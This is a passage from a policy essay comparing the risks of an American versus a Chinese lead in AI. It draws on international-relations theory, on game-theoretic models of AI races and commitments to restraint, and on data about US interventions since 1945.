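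This is the best theoretical argument for an American lead, but it has two weak points. The first is that institutions may not bind the state that built them. Schweller praised the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but doubted that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization explain as much as Ikenberry thinks. The United States has since blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases, and has suffered little for it.

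The other weak point is that Ikenberry set out to explain stable relations among the industrial democracies, so *After Victory* offers less reassurance to most third countries, which were outside that group. Guatemala was a founding member of the United Nations, but the Central Intelligence Agency still helped to overthrow its elected government in 1954.

In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) covers more of these countries because he treats unequal relations between states as ordinary. He thinks of authority as an exchange. The dominant state provides order, including some safety from violence, secure property and promises that people keep. In return, the weaker state obeys certain commands and accepts the dominant state's right to give them. The number of subjects these commands cover can vary. One weaker state may accept orders only about its alliances, while a colony takes orders about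 nearly everything.

If authority works this way, Lake expects weaker states to spend less on their own defence and to trade more openly. The dominant state should come to their aid more often in a crisis, and they should follow it into wars that barely concern them, as nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars. If the dominant state stops protecting them, they withdraw their consent. An earlier statistical study by Lake found that subordinate states spend significantly less on defence relative to the size of their economies, and he concluded that subordinate states benefit from the arrangement.

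Lower defence spending is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. A country may disarm because it trusts its protector, but also because resistance is hopeless or the protector insists. Much of the evidence also comes from hierarchies that the United States leads. Lake measures them by such things as American bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on trade, so he can say little about how China would run its own. His reasoning does suggest that China would have to offer weaker states something in return for following it. To get Kenya to follow its rules on AI, for example, Beijing would have to keep Kenya safer or richer than Washington would, for as long as Kenya was free to choose.

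### Why realists expect both to behave alike

Offensive realists think a dominant power's behavior depends very little on the character of its leaders or its constitution. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Any great power can do serious harm, and no state can be sure what another intends, now or in ten years. A state that wants to survive therefore tries to become so strong that no neighbor can threaten it, and then tries to stop any rival from doing the same elsewhere.

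Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to China in The Australian (2005). He thought the Chinese were no more principled or ethical than Americans, and no less nationalistic. He therefore expected China to try to dominate Asia and push the American military out of it, as the United States had pushed European powers out of the Americas. He has not changed his mind, and in a talk this May, Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) argued that the United States has a vital interest in stopping China from dominating East Asia.

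An article on E-International Relations, a website for scholars and students, disputes the theory. It argues that bids for regional hegemony are so risky and fail so often that a state concerned with survival should not make one. The United States succeeded because it had no strong neighbours and the European powers had little reason to contain it. China has Russia, India and Japan as neighbours and the American navy offshore, so copying America would be a poor way for it to stay safe.

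Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, makes the opposite objection in *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*, published in The National Interest. He agrees that China wants to dominate its region but thinks much of that desire comes from its political system. The CCP fears that liberal ideas will spread to its own people, so it would rather have obedient neighbours than prosperous democracies with ties to the West. A democratic China would still want a leading role in Asia, but it would not have that reason to interfere in Taipei or Seoul.

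Realists argue that the danger depends on geography, whereas the usual comparison is between democracy and dictatorship. They expect a great power to bully the states that could threaten it, which are mostly the ones nearby. On this view, people in Vietnam and the Philippines should fear a Chinese lead more, while Cubans and Panamanians should fear an American one more. Kenyans, who live far from both powers, would have less reason to fear being bullied by either.

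A large enough AI lead could weaken the protection that distance gives other states. Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that global hegemony is impossible because armies are hard to sustain across oceans and nationalism makes hostile populations very hard to rule. Autonomous weapons and automated policing might remove both obstacles. If they did, his reasoning suggests that either the United States or China would seek global hegemony, because ruling everywhere is safer than ruling one region.

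### Chinese and East Asian ideas about leadership

Most of these theories generalise from European and American history, and several scholars of East Asia think this leads to wrong conclusions. Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, draws instead on philosophers who wrote before 221 BC, while China was still divided into warring states. In *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), Yan adopts a ranking of three kinds of power from one of them, Xunzi. A tyranny relies on force and trickery and makes enemies everywhere. A hegemony, in Xunzi's narrower sense of the word, is reliable towards its allies but mainly serves itself. A humane authority governs well at home and keeps its word abroad, and other states follow it because they trust it.

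Yan advises China to become a humane authority, partly because it would then win more friends than the United States, but he does not claim that it already is one. His theory does not imply that an American or a Chinese AI hegemon would be more dangerous as such, since either could have good or bad leaders. The outcome of the period he draws on also counts against the theory, because the least humane state, Qin, won and then no longer needed friends. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist who has compared ancient China with early modern Europe, stresses that Qin conquered all its rivals by ruthless methods.

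Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses the old concept of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", to argue that political institutions should serve the world as a whole and not the interests of any nation. A world governed this way would have no outsiders, so there would be nobody to conquer or convert. American hegemony fails this standard because the United States runs it for its own benefit, and a Chinese hegemony run for China's benefit would fail too.

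William Callahan, a Britain-based scholar of Chinese politics, thinks that *tianxia* would in practice be a new Chinese hegemony. The Shanghai historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that the historical *tianxia* ranked civilised people above barbarians and depended on force. A larger lead makes Callahan's concern more serious, because if one government has a decisive advantage, nobody can leave a world order that includes everyone.

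David Kang, an American political scientist, relies more on history than philosophy. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), he counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between the start of the Ming dynasty in 1368 and the Opium War around 1840: a Chinese invasion of Vietnam in the early fifteenth century and a Japanese invasion of Korea in the 1590s. European states fought one another far more often in the same period. Korean and Vietnamese kings sent tribute to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank. In return they received recognition and trade, and they mostly ran their own countries.

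This looks a lot like Lake's bargain, with very little demanded of the weaker states. If a Chinese AI hegemon behaved the same way, it would demand deference and leave most countries alone. But the peace covered only states that shared much of China's culture. Kang himself notes that China fought constantly with the nomads to its north and west. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people, and took the land that is now Xinjiang. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang found that the Song and Ming dynasties tended to attack when they were strong and defend when they were weak, as a realist would expect.

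The old arrangement also seems unlikely to work now. A Korean king could accept a lower rank than the emperor without much trouble at home, but an elected South Korean president who did so would be in serious political difficulty. Kang's history is better evidence that China can dominate without constant conquest than that a modern Chinese government would be satisfied with ceremonial deference.

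### Three fears about a Chinese lead

Americans who call for victory over China in AI often mix up three fears. The first is that China will overthrow Western governments, perhaps on the way to ruling the world. The second is that America will lose a contest of prestige to China, which would become richer and more admired while other countries copied its system, as many once copied America's. The third is that the CCP will become too strong for anybody to overthrow, whereas an America that was far enough ahead could remove it.

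These outcomes would hurt different people. Conquest would be a disaster for almost everyone outside China. Losing the contest of prestige would hurt people whose rulers chose to copy China, but Americans would keep their own system and other governments could still choose theirs. A party that nobody can remove mostly endangers Chinese citizens, and Amodei's argument about obedient AI enforcers is partly about this danger. Protecting Chinese citizens from their own government is an odd reason for foreigners to support a race, unless they think the United States should overthrow that government when it can. The Chinese government would conclude from this argument that an American lead threatened its existence.

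People who fear Chinese conquest need evidence that China wants to rule distant countries. Opponents of an AI race reply that China is an inward-looking power. In *On China* (2011), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, described American exceptionalism as missionary because Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere. He described Chinese exceptionalism as cultural because China expects respect for its civilisation but does not claim that its institutions would suit anyone else. The modern record partly fits this view, since China has far fewer foreign bases and military allies than the United States and has overthrown fewer distant governments.

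One reason to fear an American hegemon is its zeal to spread liberal values. Liberals believe that everyone has rights, which gives them a reason to interfere when a foreign government violates those rights. This conflicts with the tolerance that, as Mearsheimer (2019) points out, liberalism ought to produce abroad, since liberals also believe that people will never agree on what a good life is. A liberal country with no serious rival is free to interfere, and a decisive AI advantage would put the United States in that position.

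But zeal sometimes helps foreigners. Britain spent money and sailors' lives for decades to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, which a purely inward-looking empire would have ignored. An inward-looking hegemon might leave foreigners in peace but share nothing with them, not even cures and income that it could easily spare. Countries that mainly want to be left alone should worry most about crusades, while people who live under a brutal government may be less sure that they want to be left alone.

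The claim that China looks inward is weaker than the contrast with America suggests. A state that attacks only its neighbours can still conquer a great deal, because each conquest gives it new neighbours. The claim also depends on accepting Beijing's view that Taiwan is a domestic matter, which most people in Taiwan do not. For decades, China also had little power to fight across an ocean and a lot to gain from trade. It grew rich by avoiding big wars, which shows that its leaders were sensible but gives little idea of what they would do if they could attack other states at little risk or expense.

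People who think China is inward-looking have themselves raised the best counterexample, the United States in 1895. A European could have called it inward-looking then, since it had a tiny army and had barely left its own continent. Three years later it took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain and annexed Hawaii, and over the following decades it sent troops into several Caribbean countries. If countries generally become aggressive once they are strong, China's past restraint is mostly evidence of its past weakness.

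The analogy is less surprising than it seems, however. By 1895 the United States had already taken about half of Mexico's territory and driven Native Americans off most of their land. A European who looked at how it treated its neighbours would have had fair warning. To apply the same test to China, one would look at its conduct in Tibet, on the border with India and in the South China Sea, rather than at what Chinese leaders say about civilisation.

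### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A hegemon needs bases, soldiers, suppliers and buyers from other countries, and getting them from willing governments takes less effort than using force. A country with a decisive AI advantage might need very little of this help. The exchange Lake describes would then become command, and the victorious state Ikenberry describes would have no reason to give up gains today to protect itself in a later decline. The leader might still treat weaker states well, but they would depend on its goodwill.

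The leader could promise in advance to behave well, but it would have to keep that promise once it no longer had anything to fear from other states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for the United States. They use the word "trampling" for an attack on another country's survival, and they want to prevent a war in which Russia or China strikes first because it expects to be trampled. They are not sure that a decisive advantage is possible, but a rival could strike first merely because it believes that one might be.

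Reassurance is harder than in an ordinary arms race for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A rival may trust the present American government but not whoever is in office when the advantage arrives, or may expect the same people to want more once they can have it.

Patell and Guest model this as a simple game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B does not know which. A signals good intentions, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive A, and that each side would lose 20 in an early war. If A loses only 10 by breaking a public promise, an aggressive A will make the promise, wait, and then break it for a net gain of 90. It will keep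 its word only if the value of dominance, *V*, is no greater than the loss from breaking the promise, *m*. In this example, *m* would have to be at least 100.

Spending money up front does not help. If A pays 10 for a peaceful gesture, the money is gone whether or not A attacks later, so the payment does not affect that choice. An aggressive A will also pay it to avoid an early war, so B learns nothing. Upkeep that A must pay whether or not it attacks, such as the running costs of a joint monitoring centre, fails for the same reason. A deposit works better in principle, because A gets it back only if it behaves well, but it would have to be enormous.

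For the near term, Patell and Guest propose a set of modest steps, none of which they think would be enough alone:

- American diplomats would keep explaining how their government means to use AI, and would listen for signs that rivals were considering an attack.
- Developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and the government would make those passages hard to remove.
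- Presidents would appoint officials with a record of restraint to the relevant posts.
- The Pentagon would tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that come out of AI.
- Congress would take back some control over first strikes and covert action.

The last step depends heavily on how the law is worded. One earlier bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-designed first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

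The more speculative proposals aim to deter or prevent the United States from trampling on weaker states. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that switch themselves off when they enter foreign airspace. It could also wire its military data centres to lose power if sensors detected an American first strike.

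Each of these measures has an obvious weakness. A country strong enough to dominate its rivals may be strong enough to take back its chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that no secret weapons or AI systems existed, which is much harder than checking known ones. An AI that refused to design weapons might still help design a successor that would. Patell and Guest accept that the US government is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

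They cite the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which could restore United Nations sanctions without a new vote to impose them, as a precedent for automatic punishment. But the example shows that automatic punishment is easier to arrange for weak states than for the strong one people are worried about. Sanctions on Iran returned under the clause in 2025, while no comparable penalty followed when the United States left the deal in 2018.

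Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure what AI can do and whether America means them harm. Moderate reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and it might have to last only until the rivals catch up. This seems right for China and Russia, but the argument offers less protection to Kenya or Bolivia, which could never threaten a preventive war and so give Washington no such reason to reassure them. Washington could also keep a promise not to destroy a country and still bully it.

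### Whether China could make the same promise

Patell and Guest leave other countries' commitments for future research, but most of their steps can be applied to China. Some would be easy, since Chinese diplomats already talk constantly about sovereignty and non-interference. The government could order every developer to train models on those principles, just as it orders them to respect "core socialist values". Outsiders could test the open-weight versions but could not tell whether the army used the same ones. Beijing also does not recognize Taiwan as sovereign, so a promise to respect sovereignty would not cover the people of Taiwan, who need it most.

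The steps that rely on domestic institutions would be much harder for China. Its constitution gives the legislature the power to decide on war and peace, but the legislature has never voted down a proposal from the party leadership. Because the party controls the media, a leader would also face little domestic backlash for breaking a promise. Xi could appoint cautious generals, but foreigners know little about how he chooses them. China's one advantage is continuity. Its leader may govern for another decade, so his promises are less likely to be undone by the next election, though they depend heavily on him.

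American institutions are better suited than Chinese ones to restraining a leader, but they are not reliable. Presidents have ordered attacks without asking Congress, and a president can abandon agreements that a predecessor signed. American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained by it. Ikenberry's claim is also strongest for commitments between democracies. China is not a democracy, and neither are most of the poorer countries that would be affected.

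The two countries are closer to equal on physical measures, such as depositing chips in a foreign warehouse, because these do not depend on either country's constitution. The deposit would be harder for China, which has few advanced chips to spare, and Chinese secrecy would make inspection more difficult. For third countries, the deposit is the most attractive idea. Brazil or Indonesia could host chips from both sides and would gain some power over whichever pulled ahead, if the arrangement was in place before either had a decisive advantage.

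## When preferring one leader justifies racing

Someone sure that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one still has to decide how much danger to accept to prevent it. Racing means developing AI faster, and somewhat less safely, to stay ahead of a rival. If that makes loss of control more likely, it endangers everyone, including the people the racers wanted to protect. A few writers have quantified this trade-off. Most of their numbers are guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see which ones the answer depends on.

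### How enmity raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that people still cite in arguments about AI races. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

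Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n* when there are *n* teams. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

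*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. Otherwise, the more the teams dread each other's success, the less safe the winner is. With *μ* at 0.3, which means that cutting corners helps a lot, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 25% | 81% |
| Two teams, capabilities known to both | 52% | 88% |
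| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 70% | 93% |

These percentages are useless as forecasts, because nobody knows what *μ* is for real AI or whether safety and speed trade off so neatly. The direction of the effect is more believable. The effect also depends on what the teams feel, whether or not those feelings are justified, so a speech in Washington warning about Chinese AI could make a race more dangerous even if everything in it were true.

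The second row shows that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When both teams can see that they are nearly tied, both cut corners on safety. The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity, because at that level the runner-up would have to take too much risk to overtake it. The leader therefore chooses complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. American and Chinese companies fall between the two cases, since they know each other's benchmark scores but not how hard it is to build superintelligence.

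### A break-even case

The same reasoning can show how much extra risk a race is worth, here with invented numbers. Somebody who prefers an American lead values it at 1, a Chinese lead at *b* and loss of control at 0, so *b* equals 1 − *e* above. If people keep control of AI, the United States has a 60 percent chance of ending up ahead without racing and an 80 percent chance with it. The risk of loss of control is 10 percent without racing, and racing adds *x*.

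Without racing, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*b*). With racing, it is (0.9 − *x*) × (0.8 + 0.2*b*). Racing pays as long as *x* stays below the point where the two are equal:

| Value of a Chinese lead (*b*) | Most extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.8 | 3.8 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 17 points |
| 0 | 22.5 points |

So a person who thinks a Chinese lead would be somewhat worse should refuse a race that adds four points of risk, and even a person who thinks it would be as bad as losing control should refuse one that adds 23 points. How high to set *b* depends on the earlier arguments about political systems.

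China can do the same calculation. If racing alone would raise its chance of leading from 40 to 60 percent, and it values an American lead at 0.2, it should accept up to 21 extra percentage points of risk. This limit is higher than the American one because China expects to lose and so has less to protect.

Now suppose that each country's racing adds 10 points to the risk of loss of control. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, the odds go back to 60–40 and the risk rises to 30 percent, so the expected value falls from 0.61 to 0.48 for the Americans and from 0.47 to 0.36 for the Chinese. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If both put *b* at 0.8, neither would start racing, since 10 points is more risk than either would accept.

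The example also leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of racing: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and everyone might lose control of AI. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival merely to stop its AI programme, especially while many officials think superintelligence is science fiction. But they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. The table's *x* should include the risk of war.

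### An estimate of the cost of ceding the race

The fullest public attempt to use realistic inputs is a forum essay, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, by a writer called niplav. It compares a race with a world in which the United States drops out and China builds transformative AI alone. Extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international project builds the AI is worth 1. The main inputs, as averages, are niplav's own guesses:

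| Who builds it first | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, with no race | 15% | 0.85 |
| International project | 2% | 1 |

niplav thought any government would do rather badly with the long-term future and gave a 35 percent chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the voters, so these inputs do not reflect a dread of the CCP.

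After 100,000 random draws, the race scored 0.754 and the Chinese project 0.722. On these guesses, ceding the race would lose about 3 percent of the value of the best option. This surprised niplav, who had expected racing to score lower.

A flaw in the simulation makes the case for racing look weaker than it should. It put China a year behind but drew the two countries' dates independently, from ranges that span decades, so America won only about 53 percent of the races. A commenter suggested drawing one date for both countries and then delaying China's by a year, give or take a year. America would then win about 84 percent of the races, and the value of racing would rise to about 0.82.

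The essay's more important assumption is that racing adds only five points to the Chinese risk. The increase is small because niplav thought that success at controlling AI depended mainly on how hard the problem is and not much on effort. Another commenter replied that this assumed the conclusion, since the usual complaint about races is that they reward whoever puts the least effort into control.

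niplav had chosen the risks to suit a typical reader. In the discussion, niplav's personal estimates were about 60 percent, mostly from races, and 45 percent without a race. With those figures, racing loses even if America is certain to win (0.38 against 0.47). The author's own beliefs therefore reverse the essay's headline.

The essay also found that campaigning for an international project is better than racing if the campaign has at least a 20 percent chance of success. niplav tested only 10 and 20 percent, and the results imply the break-even point is closer to 12 or 13 percent. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that a country whose campaign fails has given up the race. One commenter who wants a treaty pointed out that a government can propose one and keep competing until the other side signs.

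Some readers' objection that the whole exercise was false precision seems too harsh, since people who say America must race rely on similar guesses without stating them. But a difference of 0.03 between two sets of guesses is far too small to base a policy on.

### The entente and the suicide race

Amodei made the best-known case for seeking a lead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals, and use AI to gain military superiority, until those rivals would rather share in the benefits than keep competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

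Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who also works on AI safety, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West follows this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because, like proponents of the extinction doctrine, he expects that nobody will have learned to control the AI in time, so both sides will lose no matter who finishes first. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

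If Tegmark is right about control, it hardly matters which leader is better. Suppose the risk of losing control starts at 90 percent instead of 10. Someone who puts *b* at 0.2 should then accept less than two extra percentage points of risk, down from 17, because neither country is likely to get a future worth having.

Amodei rejects the view that disaster is likely by default. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he is optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, and public rules can deal with AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. A reader of Tegmark's essay thought the two men mainly disagreed about which disaster was more likely. The reader noted that Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he puts the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Whether or not the guess is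 right, someone who held both estimates would find racing much easier to justify.

Amodei accepts part of the objection. He thinks commercial competition will make it harder for companies to work on controlling AI and that only legislation can solve this. But in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Export controls are meant to avoid this problem. They lengthen the American lead by slowing China, so no American laboratory has to go faster. In the break-even example, this could raise America's chance of leading while sacrificing less safety than an all-out sprint would, although China might respond by taking more risks.

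Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and nobody could deploy more general AI until its makers could show with numbers that it was safe. The final step is awkward for third countries, because the United States and China would jointly strong-arm them into adopting similar standards. That might well be better than losing control of AI, but two large countries would still be setting rules for the rest.

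### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A large lead might also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 series of essays, that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to pause and work on safety at the critical moment. Anthropic's *2028* similarly argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressed to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that talks with China about safety would go best while America is far ahead.

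*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support, because in its model a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. But the model's leader slows down because it gains nothing by going faster. A real leader might keep racing for profit, or for fear of a rival much closer than China. An American company eight months ahead of China could be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it could not use the country's lead to slow down unless a law slowed its American competitors too.

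Recent conduct gives little sign that anyone plans to use a lead to make AI safer. According to the 2026 forum essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, Anthropic this year dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

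Basic precautions, at least, should not require a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that the tests proposed in safety bills might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a future model might cost. People at AI companies told the essay's author that most of the burden would be complexity and staff time. If testing is this cheap, fear of China is a poor reason to skip it. But testing can't make an uncontrollable model safe, and holding back such a model for a year would cost far more than testing.

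It is also unclear what happens when the pause ends. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what good it does to reach human-level AI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up. Either the leader uses the time to stop its rival for good, or the rival soon has the same technology and the same chance of losing control of it. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its strength to set up an international safety regime. As Rendall and colleagues point out, this assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

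A large lead might not be enough for that. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in May 2025, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
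- Trying to get it is still America's best option after other countries have reacted.

A person can accept the first two points and still reject racing. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not achieve its aims in either war. If AI makes both superpowers more dangerous but neither dominant, the race could end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with worse weapons. Winning would then be worth less than 1, and the difference between the two leaders would matter less.

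### Whether China is racing

The case for racing is weaker if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter rules and more public money.

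According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea spread after ChatGPT came out, when people in American policy circles came to believe that human-level AI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build such AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz cites, found that the commission's report gave no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing such AI to gain a decisive advantage.

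China's behaviour partly fits this view. It has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington now allows their sale, apparently to protect its own chipmakers, which a government in a desperate hurry would be unlikely to do. Its leaders talk more about using AI throughout the economy than about superintelligence. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, flatly rejecting the claim that China would keep going if America slowed down.

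None of this proves that China would stop. A government that wanted superintelligence might keep quiet about it, and Chinese companies are clearly trying to match the best American models, whatever the party's plans are. But the evidence does suggest that the United States would gain less by racing. If racing raises America's chance of leading from 80 to 85 percent, someone who puts *b* at 0.2 should accept only about four extra percentage points of risk. If the American effort persuades China to race too, America's chance may not rise at all.

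### Agreements and everyone else

Most of these calculations assume that the two countries cannot make a deal. Commenters on niplav's essay debated this assumption. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they expect to face each other repeatedly, since each can punish the other for cheating. But if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A race for a decisive advantage may well have a last round, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. This makes an agreement harder, though governments rarely know which round they are in, and they can watch each other's data centres.

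Many supporters of a pause would have the United States stop, see whether China joins, and start again if it does not, so they are not proposing to let China win. *Contain and Verify*, another forum essay, adds that the conditions a country would need to win permanently would also help the two sides agree to stop. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about limits on development, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be very hard to police.

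They have more hope for shared safety research, because neither country gains if the other loses control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the break-even example, somebody who puts *b* at 0.8 would prefer halving the starting risk from 10 to 5 percent to a hypothetical race that added no risk, while somebody who puts *b* at 0.2 would prefer the race.

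A joint project would change the payoffs more. niplav assumed that such a project would have a value of 1 and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, but one that two hostile governments ran together might be slow, prone to leaks or easy for one of them to capture. However, it could give seats to other countries, which neither national project is likely to do.

These models use the racers' values, which people in other countries may not share. Somebody in Taiwan may put *b* close to 0 and want America to race hard. Somebody in Kenya might value an American lead at 0.6 and a Chinese one at 0.5, which justifies about three extra points of risk from an American race. A Bolivian who thinks the two leads would be equally bad would face the danger of a race with no benefit, and one who prefers China would oppose an American race even if it were perfectly safe. The American and Chinese governments have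 little reason to count these people's losses, so the risk that looks acceptable to either is probably too high for most of the world.

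## War, intervention and territorial disputes since 1945

All of these calculations depend on a guess about how each country would behave if it led. Both have had considerable power for decades, and by most political scientists' counts the United States has used force abroad far more often than China. It has also had far more opportunity, so the raw totals are a poor guide to what either would do with an AI lead.

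### American interventions, open and secret

The most complete list of American interventions comes from the Military Intervention Project at Tufts University. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2022) reports almost 400 US interventions between 1776 and 2019, half of them after 1950. Tufts Now (2023), the university's news service, counts 114 since the end of the Cold War and 72 since 2000.

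The project defines intervention broadly, to include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Sending a carrier group to the Caribbean as a warning counts as one intervention, and so does the invasion of Iraq. The list also includes rescues, and it doesn't separate cases where people pleaded for American help from cases where the United States bombed them. Kushi and Toft think, however, that interventions with a humanitarian justification have typically failed to achieve their humanitarian aims.

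The total also depends on the sources used and the rules for what counts as an intervention. The Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)*, an earlier page from the project, gave a preliminary total of more than 500. The Congressional Research Service's list contains only about 65 percent of the project's cases.

The trend is probably more reliable than the total. *Empire by Numbers* (2025), an article on an anti-war site, cites yearly rates from the book Toft and Kushi based on the data. The United States intervened 1 to 1.5 times a year before 1945, nearly 2.5 times during the Cold War and 4.6 times after it. The rate since 2001 has been 3.6. The last year without a new intervention was 1974.

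Latin America and the Caribbean account for 34 percent of US interventions, followed by East Asia and the Pacific with 23 percent, according to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022). In recent years the United States has made fewer empty threats and used force more often. The project lists 30 cases of force or war since the attacks of September 2001. Kushi thinks this count is too low, because the project accepts only well-documented cases and the government keeps many special-forces operations secret.

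Some of the most damaging interventions involved few American soldiers. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, used archives and newly declassified files to count American attempts to overthrow foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and six open ones, according to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book. Only 25 of the covert attempts (39 percent) removed the targeted leader.

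Covert American attempts at regime change were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies, which counts against the expectation that a dominant democracy will respect other democracies. Targeted countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the government survived the attempt. Washington may have picked countries that were already unstable, so the figures don't prove that the operations caused the violence.

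A gentler method is to help the preferred side win an election. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counts a case only if a foreign government meant to help or hurt one side and took a costly step to do it. In 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to a Thai party before a parliamentary election. The paper excludes friendly remarks about a candidate and ordinary election monitoring. Of the 937 competitive national elections for the executive between 1946 and 2000, the United States interfered in 81 and the Soviet Union or Russia in 36.

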